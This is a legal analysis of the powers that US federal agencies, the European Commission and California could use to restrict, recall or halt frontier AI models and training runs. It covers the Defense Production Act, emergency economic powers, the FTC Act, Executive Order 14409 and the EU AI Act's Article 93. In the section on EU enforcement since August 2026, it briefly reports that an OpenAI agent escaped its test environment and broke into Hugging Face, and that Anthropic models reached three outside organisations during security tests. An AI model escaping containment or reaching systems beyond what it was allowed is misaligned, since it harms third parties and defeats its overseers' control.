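Export control is one of several federal powers that officials might use against a frontier model. In a 2024 memorandum, LawAI ranked these powers by how much each could contribute to federal oversight of AI. It put the Defense Production Act first, followed by export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

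Since LawAI's analysis, President Trump has rescinded the Biden executive order that had applied both the Defense Production Act and emergency powers to AI, and the Supreme Court has rejected his use of emergency powers to impose tariffs. LawAI also thought the government could probably forbid its contractors from dealing with AI companies that ignored safety conditions. That looks less certain since Judge Lin ruled against Hegseth's attempt to cut contractors off from Anthropic, although Hegseth had no statutory authority and LawAI had procurement law in mind.

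### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct industry towards military needs. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it in two steps to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September. The August draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry to 11 December. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the powers extended.

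The Act was therefore still in force in late November 2026, about two weeks from expiring. Trump had used it on 22 October to make funding available for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the power most likely to affect a training run. It lets the President make a company accept a government contract and complete it before other work, and "allocate" materials, services and facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must consider the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He must also find that the material concerned is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These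 conditions do not require anyone to have been hurt. Official guidance also treats protection against cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism as a proper use of Title I.

LawAI describes two ways the government could use this to stop AI development. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or it could order a company that fails them to put other work ahead of its frontier model. A large enough order for defensive cybersecurity work, for example, might occupy the computers the company needed for training. But the government would need real work to order, and training could resume once the company finished it.

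LawAI calls this use of Title I of the Defense Production Act unprecedentedly aggressive. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the priority power to get masks and ventilators made faster. Similarly, when Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, he wanted to force the company to supply Claude.

Critics of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction. LawAI found this objection legally dubious, but the critics were challenging a duty to report information. The objection would be much stronger against an order to stop training. After the tariff ruling, a court may well doubt that a power to allocate scarce goods includes a power to license AI models.

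The Act may also become narrower. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would confine the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill had no Senate counterpart by August. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for making the Act a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. The President cannot use the Act to seize a data centre, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953.

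Two other provisions could help a government that wanted to slow AI development without ordering anyone to stop. One of them, Section 705, lets the government demand information from companies. Biden's 2023 order apparently relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, but the statutory power remains as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

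Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements that the President approves, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits and prosecutions for carrying those agreements out. LawAI notes that such an agreement could include a pause in frontier training or an agreed pace for larger runs. Without the defence, competitors might fear that a joint slowdown would look like a cartel. An agreement cannot bind a developer that declines to join. Section 708 is one of four sections of the Act that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The administration invoked it in June 2026 to bring weapons manufacturers together over munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

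### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute in the tariff case, lets the President prohibit many transactions with foreigners once he has declared an emergency. LawAI suggests he could require American developers under it to pass a safety evaluation before selling AI subscriptions abroad, or foreign developers to pass one before selling in the United States.

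Most of this idea is still viable after the tariff ruling, because the statute lists the power to "prohibit" as well as the power to regulate. Using this statute would also avoid one of the hardest questions about the June export order, which is whether using a model counts as an export. Selling a subscription to a customer in Germany is plainly a transaction with a foreigner either way.

The trigger is harder to meet, because the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and an American company's model is a domestic product. Officials would probably argue that the threat comes from foreigners who might misuse the model. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious foreign cyber activity in 2015, and Biden's order relied on that emergency to propose requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report foreign training runs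 that might produce a dangerous model.

Congress has also exempted "information or informational materials" from the President's authority, along with personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 2020 two federal district courts relied on these exceptions to block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, because the ban would have stopped Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad.

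LawAI considers it unclear whether the exceptions cover model weights sent overseas. A developer could argue that at least a chatbot's answers are information in the ordinary sense. The government could reply that weights are machine instructions that nobody reads. It could also cite the Treasury's sanctions regulations on Iran, which protect only materials fully created by the time of the transaction. A chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks for it, so on that view the exception would not protect the answer, although it would protect a book that had already been written.

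To reach training inside the United States, the government would have to find a foreign interest in the developer's property. A foreign shareholder might supply that interest. The Japanese company SoftBank, for example, is among OpenAI's largest investors. But if the government argued that one foreign shareholder puts an entire American laboratory under emergency powers, courts would be as suspicious as they were of the tariffs.

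An older emergency power might reach training more directly. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, if he proclaims a war or national emergency and thinks closure is necessary for national security or defence. LawAI thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the servers and data centres used for AI. But the devices must be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, which shows that Congress had equipment like radio beacons in mind. No President has ever used the section, and a court might refuse to apply it to data centres.

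### Foreign technology in American networks

In May 2019 Trump used emergency economic powers to issue Executive Order 13873, on foreign information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions involving technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. One ground for a prohibition is an undue risk of "catastrophic effects" on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, so the department can act before any harm occurs.

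In June 2024 the department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky also had to stop supplying updates to American customers that September. The department normally has to give a company notice and a chance to respond before a final decision, so the process is slower than sending an is-informed letter.

The same rules could support a nationwide ban on DeepSeek's chatbot, whereas the bans discussed earlier cover only government devices. The rules would not stop DeepSeek from training a model in China. Because they depend on emergency economic powers, a chatbot company could also invoke the exception for informational materials.

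These rules do not apply to an American developer without ties to a foreign adversary, however dangerous its model. A committee of federal agencies can review foreign investments in American companies and recommend that the President block them. That power concerns ownership, so the President could not use it to stop an American-owned company from releasing a model.

### The Federal Trade Commission

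The Federal Trade Commission Act applies to purely domestic business and does not require an emergency. Section 5 forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the Commission can act before anyone is harmed.

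Section 13(b) also lets the Commission ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or "is about to violate" it. In principle, the Commission could ask a court to block a frontier model before its release. The Commission would have to persuade a judge first, which gives the developer a protection that Anthropic did not have in June.

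Suppose a developer planned to release a model that could help amateurs attack hospital computers. Patients would have no say in the release, so they could hardly avoid the injury. The developer would argue that criminals, not the company, would cause the harm, but LawAI notes that the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive or harm consumers. The Commission would also have to show that the danger outweighed the model's benefits, which could be very large if millions of people used it for ordinary work.

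The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle. In 2016 the Commission ruled against LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed patient records, and reasoned that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if its probability was low. Many people think about the risks of frontier AI in the same way. A federal appeals court doubted this reasoning when it put the order on hold, saying it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. In 2018 it struck the order down on another ground, because the Commission had demanded reasonable security without saying precisely what LabMD must do. An order not to release a named model would be specific enough, but the Commission would still have to show that serious harm was probable, and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe might not qualify.

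The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete AI models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about its face recognition feature, required the company to delete the models it had built from their pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms derived from children's data collected without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance in its stores, after the Commission alleged that its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

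These cases are useful precedents for the remedy, but all three companies settled, so no court decided whether the Commission could have imposed the terms over their objections. Each case also concerned the misuse of people's data or a system that had already harmed customers. LawAI thought the Commission might seek similar settlements, including the deletion of models, with developers that ignored safety practices, but it reported little sign that the Commission wanted to take on this role.

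The Commission has since retreated from part of the theory. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that it had accused of giving users the means to generate fake reviews. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the Act's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. After that decision, the Commission would have difficulty holding a toolmaker responsible for its users' cyberattacks.

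The Commission's interest in frontier developers has nevertheless grown. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. An investigation can supply evidence for a case, but it does not stop a model. Under section 6(b) of the Act, the Commission can also require companies to provide confidential information for an industry study without accusing them of anything.

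### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export control letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order imposes no duties on AI companies and cites only the President's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. Biden's order had relied on particular statutes to impose duties on these companies.

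Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model still under development qualifies, give the government 30 days of early access, and help officials choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. As described in the order, the test would miss a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

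The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps. A major developer might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find a serious problem. The Atlantic Council objects to putting intelligence and cyber-defence agencies in charge and leaving the government's established model evaluators in a supporting role.

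Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. It does not forbid a department to require a licence under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The June export order therefore did not breach the text, although it was hard to reconcile with the promise of a voluntary system. Section 5 also provides that the executive order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not win a case against the government merely by showing that officials had ignored the disclaimer in section 3(c).

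### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead it offered them to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had previewed the models for officials and was limiting the launch "at their request". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could.

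On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request had delayed the launch by at least twelve days.

In its public explanation, OpenAI mentioned a government request but no order or statute. Officials could not cite the review framework either, because it was not due until 1 August. Even if the framework had existed, it would have covered requests for access before a release to partners, whereas the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

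OpenAI had good reason to agree, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had received an export control letter after it refused, according to an official, to pause its own release. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note. No published evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI with such a letter, and the company may also have wanted good relations with a large customer. Whether this kind of pressure amounts to unlawful coercion depends on what officials said and how OpenAI could reasonably have understood it.

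### A framework without public terms

The 1 August deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Two days later, five senators wrote to the administration asking for details.

In mid-October, when the framework was finished but still unpublished, Conner was asking who could see it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would make countries such as Britain, which has its own institute for testing frontier models, dependent on the US government's conclusions.

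Officials have a fair reason to keep the tests secret, since a published list of what they look for could help someone build or hide a dangerous capability. That reason hardly applies to the rules on who must be tested, how long a review lasts and who decides. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they are under review.

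The administration sought a broader commitment in September, and on the 29th the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court.

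The FTC Act might give some of these promises legal force. Under the Act, a material claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people. If a developer advertised its model as independently audited under the accord and no audit had taken place, the FTC could sue. But it could not use the accord to stop a model whose developer had kept every promise and ultimately found the model dangerous.

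### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that these arrangements amount to licensing. In its account, the administration decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it, and punishes companies that do not cooperate. The Cato Institute agrees, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a similar complaint that the administration has built an arbitrary system that acts only after the fact.

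Conner wrote both the Center's article and the *Lawfare* piece on the secret framework, so the two do not independently support the charge. His hypothetical examples of abuse are still worth taking seriously. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A President could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested release its own. Such abuses would be possible because nobody outside the system can see how officials choose.

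The White House's formal position is the disclaimer in the executive order. The disclaimer is legally accurate because the review itself gives officials no power to refuse a release.

Lutnick's claim that the government had approved Fable 5's return, and Kessler's warning to developers that strayed from the voluntary framework, make it harder to argue that companies are free in practice to refuse government requests. A company that expects an export control letter if it refuses is much less free to do so.

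Two episodes in one summer are weak evidence of a settled licensing system. But one developer reportedly refused to pause and lost its product within days, while another agreed and received clearance within two weeks. Other companies will plan around that contrast whether or not officials intended it as a rule. The charge that this amounts to a licensing system would look weaker if a developer declined a request, released its model and heard nothing more from officials.

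The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the June action "may have been legitimate". It wants Congress to provide a temporary power for this, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

Officials can informally ask a developer to suspend a frontier model at any stage, including during training, without having to show a foreign threat, a scarce material or a likely injury to consumers. A developer that shares their alarm may agree the same day. A request is less likely to work on a developer that thinks its model is safe, has promised investors a launch and has lawyers who believe they can defeat an export control letter. To stop that company, the government would need a power that survives a challenge in court.

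## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has a power written for general-purpose models, whereas American officials have had to adapt old statutes or rely on requests. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the European market. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). It does so through its AI Office.

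The Act imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety and society as a whole. The Commission includes biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks in a statement quoted in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Act covers the danger of a model helping amateurs make a pathogen, which is not a ground on which a privacy authority can ban a model.

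For general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027 (European Commission, 2025).

### The measures in Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as amended to July 2026, allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure from a provider where "necessary and appropriate". Under point (a), it may request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the Union. Under point (b), it may request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an official evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. Under point (c), it may request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

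A "request" under point (c) is in effect a stop order, because a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can receive a large fine.

Point (c) requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read alone, it would let the Commission recall a model without evaluating it first. The Act's preamble, in the passage reproduced by Springlex, describes recalls as a way of enforcing providers' obligations, so a court would probably expect the Commission to identify a breach or a systemic risk that justified the recall. Neither the article nor the preamble requires that anyone has already been harmed.

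Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the main safety duties for models with systemic risk, including testing them, reducing their risks and protecting them from theft. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches those duties. To change what the provider does with the model, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and use point (b), or use point (c) directly.

### From notification to a fine

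The provider normally starts the classification process. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, after a model meets the condition for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no such risk. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative, and it publishes a list of models with systemic risk. A model can be classified this way on the basis of its capability or computing power alone.

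Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach.

A scientific panel can also start an inquiry by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, it needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. An alert does not restrict the model, but the Commission may then use its other powers to investigate.

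The next step is an evaluation under Article 92. After consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. An alert helps in investigating systemic risks but is not required. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand access to the model, including its weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the Commission's evaluators are doing.

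Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can impose a fine under Article 101 if it finds that a provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's relevant provisions, ignored a request for information, refused access for an evaluation or failed to carry out a measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

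None of these steps requires harm to have occurred. The hardest requirement to meet is the "serious and substantiated concern" in Article 93(1)(b), and a laboratory test could provide the evidence for it.

### Emergency measures

The procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also give the Commission a faster power. Article 5(3) lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence on first examination points to a breach by the provider. The measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on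 the market".

The Commission's implementing regulation contains the clearest text in force anywhere in the Union for blocking a frontier model before release, but it is open to challenge. The Commission adopted it under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which allow it to set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law, but it cannot create a new power. A provider could argue that an order blocking a product launch is much more than a detail, and that lawmakers wrote the Commission's power to impose interim measures on large online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself.

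The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability, so the procedural rules only determine how quickly it can act. This is a reasonable defence of an order against a model already on sale, but it is less convincing for an unreleased model, because Article 93 does not clearly apply before release.

A second weakness is that Article 101, which sets out the Commission's power to fine providers, does not mention interim measures. It covers failure to carry out a measure "requested under Article 93". To penalize a provider that ignored an interim order, the Commission would have to treat the order as an Article 93 measure or fine the provider for the underlying breach.

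### Enforcement since August 2026

Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained access to three outside organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

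The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

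Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". For some AI systems the Office supervises, a company may ignore a "simple" request, according to Mondaq. But Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to answer, and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. The topics she listed match the first set of August letters, so these were probably the same requests. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls the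 requests an investigation, though a request for information can precede any formal proceedings. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of the rules.

The Commission is not publicly known to have evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a measure under Article 93 or fined a model provider. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a policy organisation, wants it to move sooner. She told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

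The Commission has also been expanding its sources of evidence. It added 38 people to the AI Office, according to AP. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel that the Commission opened for engineers, contractors and other insiders at model providers. An insider's report could matter most during training, when outsiders have no model to test.

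### The exclusion for development

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act any research, testing or development of a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion in its definition of a general-purpose model. A training run for a new model seems to be development in the ordinary sense.

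Article 92 does not state that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026) reported this in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The article refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and under Article 3(63) a model still in development may not legally be a general-purpose model.

But Article 2(8) cannot remove every duty before release, because part of Article 52 would then have no purpose. That part requires a provider to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model *will* meet the condition for systemic risk. Recital 112, one of the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble, explains that training takes so much planning that a provider can know this before training ends. The Commission reads the duty the same way and says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

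The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments through which providers can show compliance, goes further. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They promise to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Soares says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not. A signatory that broke its promise about development would weaken its defence against a fine, but the code does not empower the Commission to stop training.

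The exclusion also affects the inquiry into the summer's hacking incidents. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them, probably in part because the models were being tested when they broke into outside systems. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission might cite that phrase against Anthropic, whose supposedly isolated test environments had live internet access by mistake. But the phrase fits deliberate trials much better than accidents. The Commission has a simpler argument for any model that was already on sale at the time, because the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market.

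### When internal use counts as placing on the market

A developer may use a finished model internally for months before selling it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but the AI Act does not. Whether the Act covers such use is an open question, according to Pistillo.

His argument for including internal use starts with the Act's coverage of providers that put AI *systems* into service in the Union, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that builds a model into a coding assistant for its own engineers has therefore put a system into service. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into such a system.

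Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, whereas for AI systems it also covers putting them into service. This difference could mean that lawmakers deliberately left out internal models. Apollo Research replies that frontier developers use their models inside larger systems, and recital 97 treats those models as placed on the market.

Under an exception in the same recital, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights. A developer that uses a model only to summarise its own meetings would be exempt, but one that uses it to screen job applicants probably would not, because the applicants' rights are at stake.

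The disputed case is a model that helps to build its successor. If the model writes much of the code for a product the company will sell, the Commission could call that work essential to the product. The developer could answer that human engineers would have built the product anyway, only more slowly. The developer could also cite Article 2(6), which excludes from the Act models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo would accept this defence for a model the company built only for research. The developer would find it hard to use for a general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department.

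His reading reconciles provisions that otherwise conflict, but it relies heavily on a recital, and recitals can guide how a law is interpreted but don't create duties themselves. It also depends on where the model is used. A developer whose staff use the model only in California is not obviously using it "in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies if a system's output is used in the Union, which might include code the model wrote for a European service. A developer that gives its Dublin office access would be much easier to bring under the Act.

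Even if the Act covers a model in internal use, a recall would be a poor remedy because the company has not supplied the model to anyone. Under the definition reproduced on Springlex, a provider makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model commercially in the Union, even free of charge. The Commission would instead have to evaluate the model and then require a restriction on its use as a risk-reducing measure under Article 93(1)(b).

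### A training run of 100 days

Suppose a developer that plans to sell its next model in Europe starts a training run of 10^27 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. At 10^25 operations a day, it reaches the threshold for presumed systemic risk at the end of the first day. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, by about day 15. A weekend or public holiday could add a few days, because under the procedural rules the two weeks start on the next working day. But the developer should have notified the Commission earlier, since it planned from the start to use a hundred times the threshold amount.

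If the developer waits until day 15, the run is 15 percent complete and the Commission has 85 days before it ends. The Commission could request documents at once, though the developer might claim that Article 2(8) excuses it from answering. The AI Office could ask for access to a partly trained version of the model, but the developer could refuse on the same ground. The scientific panel could send an alert if it had reason to suspect a concrete risk, but neither the alert nor the requests would stop the run.

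Article 93(1)(c) would not stop it either, because there is no product to restrict, withdraw or recall. Point (a) could at most require the developer to prepare documents or appoint a representative.

The Commission could still try to use point (b) to pause a training run, because the Act does not define "mitigation measures". It could argue that Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks throughout development, as the Code of Practice assumes, and that pausing a run is one way to reduce them. It would first need to evaluate the partly trained model and find grounds for serious and substantiated concern. It could then request a pause and fine the developer if training continued.

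A court would more likely reject the request. The Act expressly excludes development before release, and the stop powers it spells out all concern the market. Article 52 shows that lawmakers wanted the Commission to learn about large training runs early, but not that they wanted it to be able to halt them. The emergency power in the procedural rules would not help, because it requires a prima facie infringement, and training a powerful model is not in itself an infringement.

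Under Article 93(3), the Commission could make a pause binding if the developer offered it during a structured dialogue. For example, a developer alarmed by its own test results might offer to stop at day 40 until it had better safeguards. A binding commitment would be more reliable than the informal promises that American officials have obtained.

Early notice would still give the Commission time to gather information, recruit outside experts and prepare an evaluation to begin when the model reached the market. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the Commission could try to block the European release with an interim order. The developer could meanwhile finish the training run, keep the weights and release the model in other countries.

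### Fines against a provider outside Europe

The Act covers foreign providers that place models on the European market, but the Commission cannot physically enforce its orders at data centres outside the EU. If a provider ignores a recall, the main sanction is a fine, which may not be enough to make it comply.

Fines could be difficult to collect. The Commission can enforce them against assets in the member states, but American courts do not generally collect foreign governments' fines. The Commission might also hesitate to order a recall that would start a trade dispute. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

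A provider with a large European business has much more at stake than a fine, because it has customers, offices and often a subsidiary in the Union. Article 54 also requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative there. European companies would be reluctant to build products on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted by Help Net Security, expects that an order to stop using a system until its maker can prove compliance would hurt more than a fine.

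The fine may also be too small to make a provider comply. Suppose the provider with €50 billion in turnover earns €10 billion a year in Europe. A fine of €1.5 billion is less than two months of those sales, so a provider that cared only about money might pay it and leave the model on the market. The Commission would then want to keep fining the provider until it complied. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", the usual tool for this, but it neither expressly grants the power to impose them nor sets their amount.

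The objection is therefore much stronger when a company has little to lose in Europe. DeepSeek told Italy's privacy authority that European law did not apply to it, and a developer with no European assets could ignore the Commission in the same way. A company could also fully comply with a recall under Article 93 by leaving the European market, but its model would remain available everywhere else, including to anyone who wanted to use it against a target in Europe.

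## US states, Britain and China

A developer can stop serving European customers and carry on elsewhere, but leaving California would be much harder for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters there. A California court can give orders to the people who build the models as well as to those who sell them.

### California's vetoed SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million.

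Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy the developer controlled, which excluded copies that outsiders had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety protocol that set out the conditions for a shutdown, and make sure its staff followed it. Companies running large computing clusters had to be able to shut down a customer's training.

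These duties would have required developers to be able to shut down their AI systems, but no official could have ordered a shutdown without going to court. The Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, would have had to sue over a violation and ask a judge for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

The bill's main prohibition covered models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer could not have released such a model or used it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. The rule would therefore have barred most internal use, such as having the model write the company's software.

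Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. This is close to the added-risk test that Hoefer describes.

The prohibition exempted training, but the Attorney General could still have acted against a training run that breached the other duties. For example, a developer might have started training without a shutdown capability or a protocol, or might have continued after the model failed a test when it had promised in its protocol to stop. In either case, a judge could have ordered the developer to stop the run until it complied.

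The bill refers to a developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An Attorney General could also have made the bolder argument that a company breaches this duty as soon as it continues working towards a model it has good reason to think dangerous. The developer would have answered that the bill mentions the duty only when describing what a protocol must contain, and that the bill elsewhere expressly leaves training and evaluation alone.

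The largest fines required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill required neither harm nor an imminent threat for an injunction, so the Attorney General could have sought one over a missing protocol.

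Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, with too little regard for how people would use them.

### SB 53 and its penalties

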